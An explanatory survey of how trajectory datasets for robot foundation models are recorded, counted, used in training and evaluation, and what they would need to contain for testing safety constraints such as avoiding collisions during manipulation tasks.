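# Trajectory datasets for robot foundation models: how they are built, how they are used in evaluation, and what they need to contain to test safety constraints

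## Robot trajectories, foundation models and safety constraints

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can control robots across many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. It learns to act mainly from trajectories. A trajectory is a time-ordered record of one attempt at a task, containing camera images, joint positions and the robot's actions, usually recorded many times a second. Developers also test a trained model by letting it produce new trajectories. Most of these tests check whether the robot finished the task, but many do not check whether it hit, spilled or broke anything in the process.

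Suppose a robot arm is at a table, with a cup in front of it, a shelf on the far side and a vase in between. Someone types "Put the cup on the shelf". Here are three time steps from the arm's attempt, showing only three of its joints and using invented numbers.

| Time | Camera image | Joint state | Instruction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Open gripper around the cup, vase to the right | Shoulder 10°, elbow 95°, wrist −40°, gripper open | Put the cup on the shelf | Keep the hand still, close the gripper |
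| 3.5 s | Cup in the air, level with the vase and close to it | Shoulder 38°, elbow 70°, wrist −22°, gripper closed | Put the cup on the shelf | Move the hand 1 cm forward and 0.5 cm up, keep the gripper closed |
| 6.0 s | Base of the cup on the shelf, vase behind it | Shoulder 61°, elbow 48°, wrist −15°, gripper closed | Put the cup on the shelf | Keep the hand still, open the gripper |

At ten records a second, a seven-second attempt fills seventy such rows. The actions here are small movements of the hand, though other robots take joint torques or hand velocities. No column holds the distance between the cup and the vase, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it from the image or, if the scene is simulated, read it from the simulator.

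### The record and the policy

An episode is one attempt, from the moment the scene is ready until the robot stops or runs out of time. A trajectory is the record of an episode, though dataset descriptions often use the two words interchangeably. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded or generated as an example to imitate, for instance by a person steering the arm by remote control. A rollout is a trajectory produced by a trained model moving the arm. The table above would have the same columns in either case, but the data would reflect the habits of whichever operator or model controlled the arm.

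A policy is a trained model that turns observations and an instruction into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to text. A robot's embodiment is its body, including its joints, gripper and sensors. An arm with six joints cannot directly use joint angles recorded from an arm with seven. According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), no single format for action data yet works across embodiments and keeps the data's physical meaning.

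Each row of the table can be written as $(o_t, s_t, l, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the camera images at time step $t$, $s_t$ is the robot's measurements of its own body (proprioception), $l$ is the language instruction and $a_t$ is the action. Papers define these symbols differently. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes the robot's state in $o_t$. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses $s_t$ for the complete state of a simulated scene, from which the policy receives only camera views and proprioception. A safety check that runs in a simulator may therefore use information that the policy never received.

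Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In the notation above, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\,l)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

Here, $\theta$ represents the network's adjustable parameters and $D$ is the set of demonstrations with their instructions. One demonstration of $T$ time steps is written $\tau$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all demonstrations. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \ldots)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, given the instruction and the images and robot states up to that step. At 6.0 seconds, the demonstrator opened the gripper. This step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the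 probability is 0.1. Some policies output a continuous movement without an explicit probability, so their developers replace the logarithm with another measure of error, such as the distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

This formula has no term for the vase. If the demonstrator brushed against the vase, the loss counts that as the correct action. The loss also covers only the situations that demonstrators got into. Hong and Ren (2026) argue in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* that fitting a fixed set of data is not enough, because a policy has to do well on the trajectories its own actions produce. A policy that drifts two centimetres towards the vase may receive an image unlike any in the demonstrations, and it still has to choose its next action.

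### Pretraining, post-training and evaluation

Developers use trajectories in pretraining, post-training (also called fine-tuning) and evaluation. Papers differ on where pretraining ends and post-training begins. Li and colleagues use "pretraining" only for training on web images and text, and count all training on robot demonstrations as fine-tuning. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines pretraining as the stage that gives a vision-language model its basic capacity to act, and post-training as the stage that adapts the resulting general policy to a particular task, setting or computing budget. The survey's definition is more convenient for discussing trajectories because it allows robot data in both stages.

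In *A1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) openly document how they pretrained, fine-tuned and evaluated a robot model. They started from an existing vision-language model and pretrained it on six public robot datasets and 15,951 trajectories of their own. They added their own data because models trained only on the public data often did much worse on the robots in their laboratories, which had different hardware, sensors and control interfaces. They then fine-tuned the model for specific robots and tasks. To evaluate it, they had it perform tasks and counted successes. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 56.7% of the time on average across four physical robots.

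Post-training can use a policy's own experience as well as demonstrations. Hong and Ren write the post-training loss as a weighted sum, with weight $1-\alpha$ on a fixed dataset and weight $\alpha$ on experience that the policy gathers by acting. When $\alpha = 0$, the policy trains only on the fixed dataset. The evaluation project *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) stores its test rollouts on physical arms in LeRobot, a common file format for robot data, so that other developers can train on them. Each rollout includes synchronised video, robot state, actions and a success label.

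Most robot benchmarks evaluate a policy on new rollouts. Robot researchers also use the usual machine learning procedure, which is to hold back some demonstrations and measure how far the policy's predicted action at each step lies from the recorded one. According to *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the main score on LIBERO and on the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa is based on whether the robot met the goal condition before time ran out. The yes-or-no test for that condition is called the success predicate.

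There is good evidence for preferring rollouts. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the prediction error of 27 policies on held-out demonstrations with their success rates in simulation. If lower error always meant higher success, the rank correlation would be −1. For plain average error, it was −0.61. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, it was +0.90, so policies with larger errors tended to succeed more often. Huang, Zheng and colleagues explain that long free movements dominate the average, even though there are many acceptable ways to carry a bottle through the air, while the grasp that decides the outcome lasts only a moment. When they counted error only in the decisive stretches and allowed for small differences in timing, the correlation improved to −0.87. They still treat physical rollouts as the gold standard.

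*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports similar evidence from dexterous manipulation. It tested whether any of 67 measures computed on held-out episodes tracked success on the robot. Five did, for one family of policies on one insertion task, and those five were effectively a single measure of smoothness. None of the 67 tracked how often the robot picked the object up. The suggested reason is that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed recordings do not reproduce. Likewise, if nobody knocked the vase over in the recording, comparing a policy with the recording cannot show what the policy would do after a bump.

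### Finishing the task and keeping the constraint

A safety constraint is a condition on how a robot carries out a task. In the cup example, the goal is for the cup to end up on the shelf, and the constraint is that nothing touches the vase. A rollout can end in four ways, depending on whether it meets the goal and whether it satisfies the constraint.

| | Nothing touches the vase | The arm or the cup hits the vase |
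|---|---|---|
| **The cup ends up on the shelf** | Safe success | Unsafe success: the cup arrives, but the vase has tipped over on the way |
| **The cup does not end up on the shelf** | Safe failure: the gripper misses the cup and the arm stops | Unsafe failure: the arm hits the vase and drops the cup |

A success predicate that checks only the cup merges the two cells in each row. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, so under their definition a robot that tips the vase has not done what its owner asked. This seems to describe what people want, but combining the goal and constraints into a single score loses information, because the score cannot separate a policy that drops cups from one that delivers them and wrecks the table. A combined score also breaks comparison with older results, which is why Fan and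 colleagues keep the original success predicates unchanged and compute safety separately.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on household tasks and found that between 6 and 21% of the successful rollouts were unsafe, meaning that they broke a safety rule. Such percentages need checking because papers use different denominators. If the cup reaches the shelf in 60 of 100 attempts, and the arm hits the vase in 15 of those 60, unsafe successes make up 15% of all rollouts but 25% of the successful ones.

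A robot that fails a task without violating a safety constraint may simply not have moved. Peng and colleagues therefore separately count rollouts in which the robot made no contact with any relevant object, which they call "vacuous-safe". Before fine-tuning, the models they tested satisfied the safety constraints in 78 to 83% of rollouts but completed almost no tasks, and at least half of those safe rollouts were vacuous-safe.

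### Single moments, order and duration

A program can check a constraint like "Do not touch the vase" one time step at a time, with no memory of earlier steps. If the robot touches the vase at any step, the trajectory violates the constraint.

The constraint "Do not release the cup before it rests on the shelf" concerns the order of events. The gripper may be open before the grasp and after the cup is standing on the shelf, so an open gripper doesn't by itself show a violation. If the gripper opens while the cup is still three centimetres above the shelf, the cup may drop, wobble and come to rest in the right place. The last image of that rollout could look the same as that of a careful one.

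*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks several such conditions on robot rollouts. Some concern duration. The grasp must stay stable from the moment the robot takes hold of an object until it lets go, and the released object must then settle without rolling or falling. Others concern order, such as letting go of an object only once it is fully inside a cabinet. Whether a constraint can be checked at a single moment depends partly on the available signals. If the data include contact between cup and shelf, a program could detect the early release in one time step by finding an open gripper next to an unsupported cup. Under *SafeManip*'s hygiene rule, a robot that has touched raw food must not touch a clean bowl until it has been through a cleaning step. Checking this rule requires the earlier steps of the trajectory, because the moment of contact with the bowl can look the same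 whether or not the cleaning took place. Engineers can write all these constraints as formulas in a temporal logic, which a program then checks against the trajectory.

### Why there is no web of robot data

Training data was easier to get for language models than for robots, because people had already written the text. Text also supplies its own training signal, since the model learns to predict each next word from the words before it. The web holds an enormous amount of video too, but a video of someone putting away a cup does not include the motor commands $a_t$ that behaviour cloning needs. Recovering precise three-dimensional motion from flat video remains very hard.

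In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset of remotely operated robots then amounted to about one year. Robot datasets have since grown, and the real-robot data for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) alone total 20,535 hours, or about two and a third years. The comparison is rough because an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot operation. Robot data are also scarce when measured in tokens, the small units into which models divide their data. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites an estimate that Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot data, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text collections used to train large language models.

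Real-robot datasets grow slowly because every hour of recording requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*). Recording accidents costs more because damaged objects have to be replaced. Peng and colleagues say they study unsafe behaviour mostly in simulation because physical damage is expensive and hard to undo.

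## Recording robots operated by people

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot in real time while a computer records its sensor readings and commands. The resulting trajectories contain motor commands that the robot can use, which web video lacks. They also reflect how the operator chose to move, and most operators would carry a cup well clear of a vase.

### A recording session

For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), data collectors recorded one type of arm, the seven-jointed Franka Panda, in homes, offices and laboratories. At the start of a session, a collector wheels the arm, on its portable desk, to a new place such as a corner of a kitchen. The collector points two tripod cameras at the workspace (a third sits on the robot's wrist) and calibrates them with a checkerboard, whose known pattern lets software work out each camera's position. Anyone who later wants to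 estimate the distance between the robot's hand and a vase will need those positions.

The collector then enters every task the scene allows, and a program picks one at random before each episode so people don't keep choosing the easy tasks or the nearest objects. Occasionally the program also prompts the collector to change the scene, such as by changing the lighting, nudging the robot's base or adding an object. After up to 100 trajectories, or about 20 minutes of recorded movement, the collector moves the robot somewhere else.

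Other projects keep the surroundings fixed. For *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded a pair of arms on a table with white walls on three sides, and varied only the objects and their starting positions within each task. The walls keep distractions out of the images, which makes test results less noisy, but they also narrow the range of backgrounds in the training data.

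Many operators move the robot with a leader arm, a copy of the robot's arm that they push around by hand. A computer reads the leader's joint angles many times a second and sends them to the robot as targets. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the computer reads only the position and orientation of the operator's hand, $x_t$. It must find joint angles $q_t$ for which $f(q_t) = x_t$, where $f$ gives the pose of the robot's hand for any set of joint angles. A seven-jointed arm can usually hold its hand in the same pose with its elbow in many places, so the software chooses where the elbow goes. That choice can determine whether the elbow hits a nearby vase.

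Khazatsky and colleagues used VR controllers, and Allshire and colleagues used leader arms. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMIND*, chose the device to suit the robot. Their operators drove single arms with 3D-printed leader arms, a two-armed robot with a second pair of robot arms, and a humanoid with a motion-capture suit. Leader arms are usually passive, meaning they cannot push back against the operator's hand, so an operator can notice the robot brushing against a vase only by seeing or hearing it.

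During an episode, the computer records several data streams at different rates. In *FineART* (2026), a dataset of 1,718 hours from two-armed robots, the cameras take 30 images a second, the control loop runs 50 times a second and the joint log gains 300 entries a second. To build the rows of a trajectory, software has to match each image with the joint state at the same moment, so the devices need a common clock. If the camera and joint clocks differ by 50 milliseconds while the hand moves at half a metre per second, the hand's position in the image will differ from its position in the joint log by 2.5 centimetres, which is enough to make a near-miss look like a collision. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) synchronised its devices with the Network Time Protocol, a standard method for setting computer clocks over a network.

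A person usually decides when an episode on a physical robot ends. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test bed for humanoid robots, ends simulated episodes automatically once the goal conditions hold, but lets the operator decide when to end physical ones. In DROID, the data collector also marks each trajectory as successful or not. Because this label records task success, it probably would not distinguish safe successes from unsafe ones.

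Someone then puts the objects back for the next attempt. This reset takes working time but adds nothing to the recorded hours.

Quality checks come last. Wu and colleagues first skim each video for missing or frozen frames. Inspectors then go through it in slow motion or frame by frame, looking for eight listed faults, and log the time and nature of each one. For *FineART*, separate teams write the task descriptions and audit a sample of them.

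### From two scenes to 564

Google's 2022 RT-1 dataset, which some collections list as Fractal, contains 130,000 demonstrations from two scenes. BridgeData V2 followed in 2023 with 60,100 trajectories from 24 scenes. People operated the robot, a low-cost WidowX arm, in about 85% of these trajectories, and scripts controlled it in the rest. RH20T contains 13,000 trajectories from seven scenes, recorded with calibrated cameras. These figures come from a comparison by Khazatsky and colleagues, who count a scene as new only if the workspace changes substantially.

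Researchers at 21 institutions built Open X-Embodiment by converting existing datasets to a common format. The resulting collection had 1.4 million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because quality varies widely and the descriptions of language and actions are noisy. It covered only about 300 scenes when DROID appeared.

To collect varied data without mixing hardware, Khazatsky and colleagues set up 18 identical robots at 13 institutions for DROID. Over 12 months, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful trajectories in 564 scenes. To test whether the number of scenes mattered, the team trained some policies on 7,362 trajectories from 20 scenes and others on the same number of trajectories drawn at random from the whole dataset. The policies trained on more scenes did better when the test included unfamiliar objects or clutter. Each comparison used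 only ten rollouts per task and setting, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

### Present scale

More recent datasets contain thousands of hours of recordings. AgiBot World comes from more than 100 wheeled humanoids of the same model. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists over a million trajectories from 217 tasks in the dataset, and Allshire and colleagues give its length as about 3,000 hours. RoboMIND is smaller but includes four kinds of robot, and its successor, *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), has 310,000 trajectories from two-armed robots.

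Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K in June 2026 and describe it as the largest open teleoperation dataset. It covers 195 tasks, including folding boxes and taking credit cards out of a wallet. Most public datasets come from laboratories or purpose-built workstations, but BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) comes from real homes in Southeast Asia. Its operators control the whole body of a Unitree G1 humanoid as it restocks fridges, sweeps floors and hangs keys on hooks.

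| Dataset | Robots | Trajectories | Hours | Scenes | Sensors | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Franka Panda arm | 76,000 | 350 | 564 | Three stereo cameras, robot state | About 16,000 released and labelled, but not counted in the total |
| RoboMIND | Two single arms, a two-armed robot and a humanoid | 107,000, about 30,000 of them simulated | 305.5 | Domestic, kitchen, office, retail and industrial settings | Colour and depth cameras, robot state | About 5,000 released separately, with causes |
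| AgiBot World | AgiBot G1 humanoid on a wheeled base | Over 1 million | About 3,000 | 106 | — | — |
| ABC-130K | Two six-jointed YAM arms | 134,806 | 3,553 | Walled workstations of one design | One overhead and two wrist cameras, joint positions | Not stated |
| HIW-500 | Unitree G1 humanoid | — | Over 500 | Homes in Southeast Asia | Stereo cameras on head and wrists, 29 joints, inertial sensor, odometry | Not stated |

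Comparing datasets by number of trajectories can give a very different result from comparing them by hours. ABC-130K has less than twice as many trajectories as DROID but ten times as many hours, because its episodes average about 95 seconds and DROID's about 17.

Companies also hold data they do not release. Allshire and colleagues developed their models on 7,000 hours of internal recordings, about twice the size of the public release. They fine-tuned policies for four delicate tasks. On every task, the policy pretrained on the 7,000 hours beat the one pretrained on the public data, which gives developers a reason to keep recording.

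### Why counts of the same corpus differ

Trajectory counts for a well-known dataset can differ several-fold between papers. RH20T's developers reported 110,000 trajectories, a figure Allshire and colleagues repeat. Khazatsky and colleagues explain that this figure counts each camera's recording separately, so one attempt filmed by eight cameras would count as eight trajectories. Counting each attempt once gives 13,000.

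Reported episode counts for DROID differ because some include failed attempts and others are filtered. Its developers count 76,000 successes. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* gives 92,000, which matches the successes plus the roughly 16,000 attempts that operators marked as unsuccessful. For *MolmoAct2* (2026), a robot model trained partly on DROID, the developers kept only the 74,604 episodes that were marked successful, had at least one valid instruction and contained no long pauses.

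RoboMIND's 107,000 trajectories include 30,035 from simulation, so about 77,000 come from physical robots. But Wu and colleagues list all 107,000 in a table of real-world datasets.

Task counts vary even more because there is no standard definition of a task. Khazatsky and colleagues count the different verbs in the instructions, which gives two for RT-1. Wu and colleagues list 700 tasks for RT-1. For their statistics on ABC-130K, Allshire and colleagues merged labels that differed only in wording, such as "sorting legos into containers" and "sort the legos into the containers".

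A dataset's name may also cover several releases. AGIBOT, which made AgiBot World, has begun publishing another dataset, AgiBot World 2026, in five phases, the first of which contains hundreds of hours of data. When comparing models by their training data, it helps to know which release each one used and how much of it. RLDX-1, for instance, uses a sample of 275,000 of the million episodes in AgiBot World.

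### Cost, speed and resets

A recorded hour costs much more than an hour of the operator's pay. Let $w$ be the operator's hourly pay and $h$ the hourly cost of the robot and workspace. If the robot records for a share $u$ of working time and a share $k$ of the recordings passes the quality check, one usable hour costs

$$c = \frac{w + h}{u\,k}$$

In an invented example where operators earn \$25 an hour, equipment costs \$5 an hour, half the time is spent recording and 80% of recordings are kept, a usable hour costs \$75. Cheaper robots reduce only the equipment cost, $h$. Allshire and colleagues' workstation costs about \$8,000, compared with \$30,000 for the AgiBot G1, but its operators still have to reset the scene after each attempt.

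DROID shows how slowly recorded hours can accumulate. Its 350 hours, collected on 18 robots over 12 months, average about 22 minutes per robot per week. Moving to a new scene after every 20 minutes of recording must have taken a good part of the remaining time, but the robots probably also stood idle for much of the year, and the total excludes failed attempts.

Operators also work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), two people used a VR headset and a foot controller to drive a humanoid through two construction tasks. Carrying a tool took about 72 seconds, compared with 4 by hand, and painting took 149 seconds, compared with 47. The operator who had used VR before was faster on both tasks. Long sessions overheated the robot's motors. An hour of data recorded this way contains far less activity than an hour of ordinary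 work, and a policy trained on it by behaviour cloning will tend to copy the slow pace.

Skill varies widely even among regular operators. In the T-shirt folding data that Allshire and colleagues studied, one operator averaged 59 seconds per demonstration, while another averaged 205 seconds and folded less neatly. The researchers added the operator's identity to the instruction during training, then prompted the same policy to fold in each operator's style. It finished 8 of 10 shirts in the faster operator's style and 5 of 10 in the slower operator's style, where most of the folds were poor. Ten attempts per style is a small sample, but the difference in neatness matches the demonstrations. If policies learn how neatly an operator folds, they probably also learn how much room the operator leaves around a vase.

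Training only on the faster operator's demonstrations did not help. The resulting policy finished 2 of 10 shirts, compared with 4 of 10 for a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations without operator identities. The smaller set probably contained too few situations.

### What careful operators leave out

Wu and colleagues describe how they keep collisions out of their data. They rotate operators so that everyone can rest, because tiredness and distraction cause mistakes. Their inspectors then look for eight faults, including needless contact between the arm and an object, collisions between the gripper and its surroundings before a grasp, repeated grasps, and jerky movements. A trajectory in which the cup reached the shelf after the arm had brushed the vase would fail this inspection, so the check removes unsafe successes as well as failed tasks.

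The 5,000 failures that Wu and colleagues release may also leave out attempts that succeeded despite a collision. Both of the examples they illustrate are failed tasks. In one, a plate slips out of a rack, and in the other, the gripper opens and drops a carrot.

Khazatsky and colleagues kept more of their failed attempts in DROID. These make up about 17% of all recorded trajectories, and anyone can download them. Wu and colleagues' comparison table nevertheless lists DROID as having no failure data. DROID's success-or-failure label does not distinguish a dropped cup from a broken vase, and Khazatsky and colleagues left the failed attempts out when they trained their own policies. The surgical dataset's developers collected exactly 100 successful trials for each subtask, which does not show how many attempts failed or why.

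The claim that near-misses are rare in these datasets is an inference. A hand that passes one centimetre from the vase touches nothing, so the pass would not be marked as a failure or as any of the eight faults. If such passes are rare, it is because operators kept their distance, which they have good reason to do, especially with a heavy arm in somebody's kitchen. The slow movements on the building-site tasks fit this explanation, but a poor view or an awkward control device could also have caused them. Testing the claim would require measuring the smallest gap between robot and object in each trajectory, which not every dataset's sensors allow.

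Some light contacts probably remain in the data. An operator using a passive leader arm may not notice a touch, and an inspector can miss one that the cameras do not show. If a project checks only whether the task succeeded, it will include these touches in demonstrations it counts as good. Teleoperated data may therefore contain unlabelled bumps but very few of the serious collisions that a safety test most needs to recognise.

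*OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) provides evidence of what a model misses when it learns only from demonstrations. The researchers trained a model to predict the images that would follow a given series of actions. In a simulated test with 16 possible outcomes from the same starting state, the model picked the right one 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. After they added training data in which the robot took other actions from the same states, the figure rose to 71.3%. The experiment did not measure safety, but a model trained only on wide, careful movements around a vase could have the same gap and little basis for predicting what a closer pass would do.

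Teleoperation can also capture failures when a team plans for them, since operators can fail on purpose. The dataset in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) contains 4,545 failed trajectories and 657 successful ones, and operators produced nearly all of them by teleoperation. For *WorldLine* (2026), a model that predicts video from robot actions, the developers recorded missed grasps, slipping objects and unintended collisions under controlled conditions. A staged collision may still look different from an accident because the operator knows it is coming.

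Allshire and colleagues trained a box-folding policy that scored only 24%, even after training on ten extra hours of demonstrations recorded under stricter instructions. They then let the policy run, and an operator took over whenever it struggled and finished the job, a procedure known as DAgger (dataset aggregation). They kept the whole recording, including the part before the operator stepped in, and credit these corrections with making the policy work well. Such recordings contain states close to failure that ordinary demonstrations rarely reach. But an operator who sees the arm heading for a vase will presumably take over before it gets there, so the data will contain more rescues than collisions.

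## Recording people with hand-held grippers and head-mounted cameras

Teleoperation is slow and requires a robot throughout recording. Two cheaper methods don't need a robot. In one, a person does the task while holding a gripper fitted with sensors. In the other, the person works bare-handed while a head-mounted camera films, and software estimates the pose (position and orientation) of each hand. Both methods record the path of a hand but not the joint angles a robot would need to follow it.

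### From a hand-held gripper to a robot action

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMI, a 3D-printed gripper with two soft fingers that a person closes with a trigger. Its only sensor is a GoPro camera with a very wide-angle lens, mounted behind the fingers. The gripper costs \$73 to make, and the camera and its accessories cost \$298. The robot later carries the same fingers and camera in the same arrangement, so its images look much like the recorded ones.

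To record "Put the cup on the shelf", a person first moves the gripper slowly around the scene for about a minute while its GoPro films. Software builds a map from this video. The person then performs the task repeatedly, making one video per attempt. The software estimates the camera's position and orientation in each frame by comparing the image with the map and using the GoPro's motion sensors. This procedure is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). Chi and colleagues checked the results against a motion-capture system and found an average error of 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5° in orientation. The method needs visible texture, so it works poorly in a room with bare white walls.

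The camera cannot move relative to the gripper, so its pose also gives the gripper's pose. Printed markers on the fingers show how far apart they are. The software now has a path through the room, but a robot in another building cannot use the room's coordinates. It therefore converts the path into relative motion:

$$a_{t,i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}$$

Here, $T_t$ is a matrix containing the gripper's pose at time $t$, and $a_{t,i}$ is the gripper's pose $i$ steps later, relative to its pose at time $t$. If the gripper moves five centimetres in the direction it is pointing, the action is "five centimetres forward", wherever the recording took place.

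Chi and colleagues tested this choice by having a robot turn an espresso cup and set it on a saucer. The policy succeeded in all 20 attempts with relative motion, in 16 when each action gave only the change since the previous step, and in 5 with absolute coordinates. They suspect that small errors in aligning the map with the robot's base caused the failures with absolute coordinates.

Recording this way is quick and can be done in many places. Three people collected 1,400 demonstrations of a task with a cup at 30 locations in 12 person-hours. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two new locations, while a policy trained only on laboratory recordings failed all 20 of its attempts there.

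### Rejecting motions the robot cannot perform

As with a VR controller, software has to work out the robot's joint angles from the recorded hand poses, a step called inverse kinematics. Some poses have no solution because they are out of reach or would bend a joint too far. Chi and colleagues can filter out demonstrations with such poses once they know the type of robot and where its base will stand. Unfiltered motions can cause failures later. When they ran the cup policy on a Franka arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and both failures came from joints reaching their limits, which mounting the arm elsewhere could have avoided.

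*XRZero-G0* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of checks. Operators wear a virtual-reality headset and a backpack computer, and hold grippers attached to the headset's controllers. The headset tracks the controllers to within about four millimetres. Software discards badly blurred images and thins out stretches in which nothing moves. It then maps the hand path onto a model of the target robot and solves for the joint angles. A kinematic filter rejects segments that exceed a joint limit, risk the arm hitting itself or pass through a singularity, a configuration in which a small hand movement can require very fast joint movements.

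Finally, the team replays a random sample of the remaining trajectories on the robot, without letting it correct itself, and checks whether the robot completes the task. Up to 85% of the data prove valid. The listed checks do not cover collisions with furniture or other objects in the room.

### Ten robot-free episodes for each robot episode

A filtered path still lacks information about how a particular robot moves. Wang and colleagues list motor delays, friction and joint limits among the things a policy must learn from the robot itself. To find out how much robot data this takes, they trained one policy on 500 teleoperated episodes and another on 500 robot-free episodes plus 50 teleoperated ones. With their Wall-OSS model, both versions succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 75% of the time at picking bananas. They report that policies trained on the mixture matched or came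 close to those trained only on robot data across five tasks.

The comparison does not include a policy trained on the 50 robot episodes alone, so it is unclear how much the other 500 contributed. The reported percentages are also consistent with as few as eight rollouts per task, in which case one rollout would change a result by 12.5 percentage points.

By the paper's own figures, the mixture cuts data costs by a factor of about 6.7, which is substantial but less than the factor of twenty claimed in the abstract. Wang and colleagues estimate that a robot-free episode costs one-twentieth as much as a robot episode. The 500 robot-free episodes therefore cost as much as 25 robot episodes, and adding the 50 real robot episodes brings the total to 75, compared with 500 robot episodes without the mixture.

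They also trained policies without any robot data. After training on 2,000 episodes of flower arranging, the better model succeeded 70% of the time with the robot at one height and 60% at another. The operators had moved around freely while recording, which probably helped the policy cope with the change in height.

### Xiaomi-Robotics-1

In July 2026, Xiaomi's robotics team published the largest test of UMI data among these projects. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of trajectories recorded with UMI grippers and head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. A vision-language model captioned all the trajectories in about two weeks. The developers describe removing idle stretches from their post-training data but don't mention checking whether a robot could perform the motions in the pretraining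 data.

Post-training uses about 10,000 hours of trajectories. More than 7,200 hours come from Xiaomi's own two-armed and mobile robots, which supply 85% of the samples drawn during this stage. Over 1,000 hours are UMI recordings with instructions phrased the way people normally address a robot. The rest come from public datasets, including DROID and BridgeData V2. The model thus learns general hand movements from people before learning to carry them out on particular robots.

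For their scaling tests, Guo and colleagues had enough computing power to use only about 20,000 hours of the UMI data. They pretrained models of three sizes on all of those hours, and also pretrained the medium-sized model on smaller shares of them, then post-trained every model. They tested each model on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa in places that were not in its training data.

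| Model size (parameters) | UMI pretraining data | Average success on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | None | 26% |
| 5 billion | About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5 billion | About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5 billion | About 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2 billion | About 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10 billion | About 20,000 hours | 79% |

The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate, and the next 17,500 added 22 percentage points. The shoe task improved most. The model without UMI pretraining never completed it, while the one pretrained on 20,000 hours succeeded 75% of the time. With only 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error on held-out recordings began to rise during training, a sign of overfitting. Results were still improving at 20,000 hours, but the tests do not show how much the other 80,000 hours add.

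The team also fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on four new tasks, using 36 hours of demonstrations in total. With ten attempts per task, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts (75%), compared with 16 (40%) for $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. The gap was particularly large for loading paper into a printer, where Xiaomi's model succeeded in 70% of attempts and the better of two comparison models in 20%. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 57.4% of attempts, although this fell to 32.1% on multi-step tasks absent from training.

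For the fine-tuning tests, the developers also scored partial progress using milestones such as grasping a phone and closing the lid of its box. None of the milestones concerns collisions.

### From bare hands to robot actions

Even a light gripper slows people down. In Chi and colleagues' cup task, operators using the UMI gripper worked at 48% of the speed of a bare hand, though more than three times as fast as operators teleoperating a robot with a 3D mouse. Recording bare hands also captures finger movements that a two-fingered gripper cannot make.

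Recording can be as simple as strapping a smartphone to someone's head. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) reports for CNN that Micro1 has about 4,000 people filming chores in 71 countries. They send it over 160,000 hours of video a month, more than the whole Xiaomi pretraining corpus. But that total includes all submitted video, and the founder of Objectways, another supplier, told Yang that only about half of what his contractors submit is usable.

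Turning such video into actions requires tracking both the camera and the hands. If software tracked only the hands, a stationary hand would appear to move whenever the person turned their head. Hoque, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2025) recorded *EgoDex* with the Vision Pro headset, whose calibrated cameras track the wearer's head and 25 joints in each hand 30 times a second. The dataset has 829 hours of video and 338,000 episodes of 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces and slotting in batteries. Each joint estimate comes with a confidence value, which falls to zero when the joint is completely hidden. Estimating hand poses afterwards from ordinary video is less reliable, because there is usually only one viewpoint and the camera's position is unknown.

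Hoque and colleagues turn these measurements into an action of 48 numbers. For each hand, three numbers give the wrist's position, six give its orientation, and fifteen give the positions of the five fingertips. These positions and orientations are relative to the camera's current position, so the software can compare movements recorded in different rooms.

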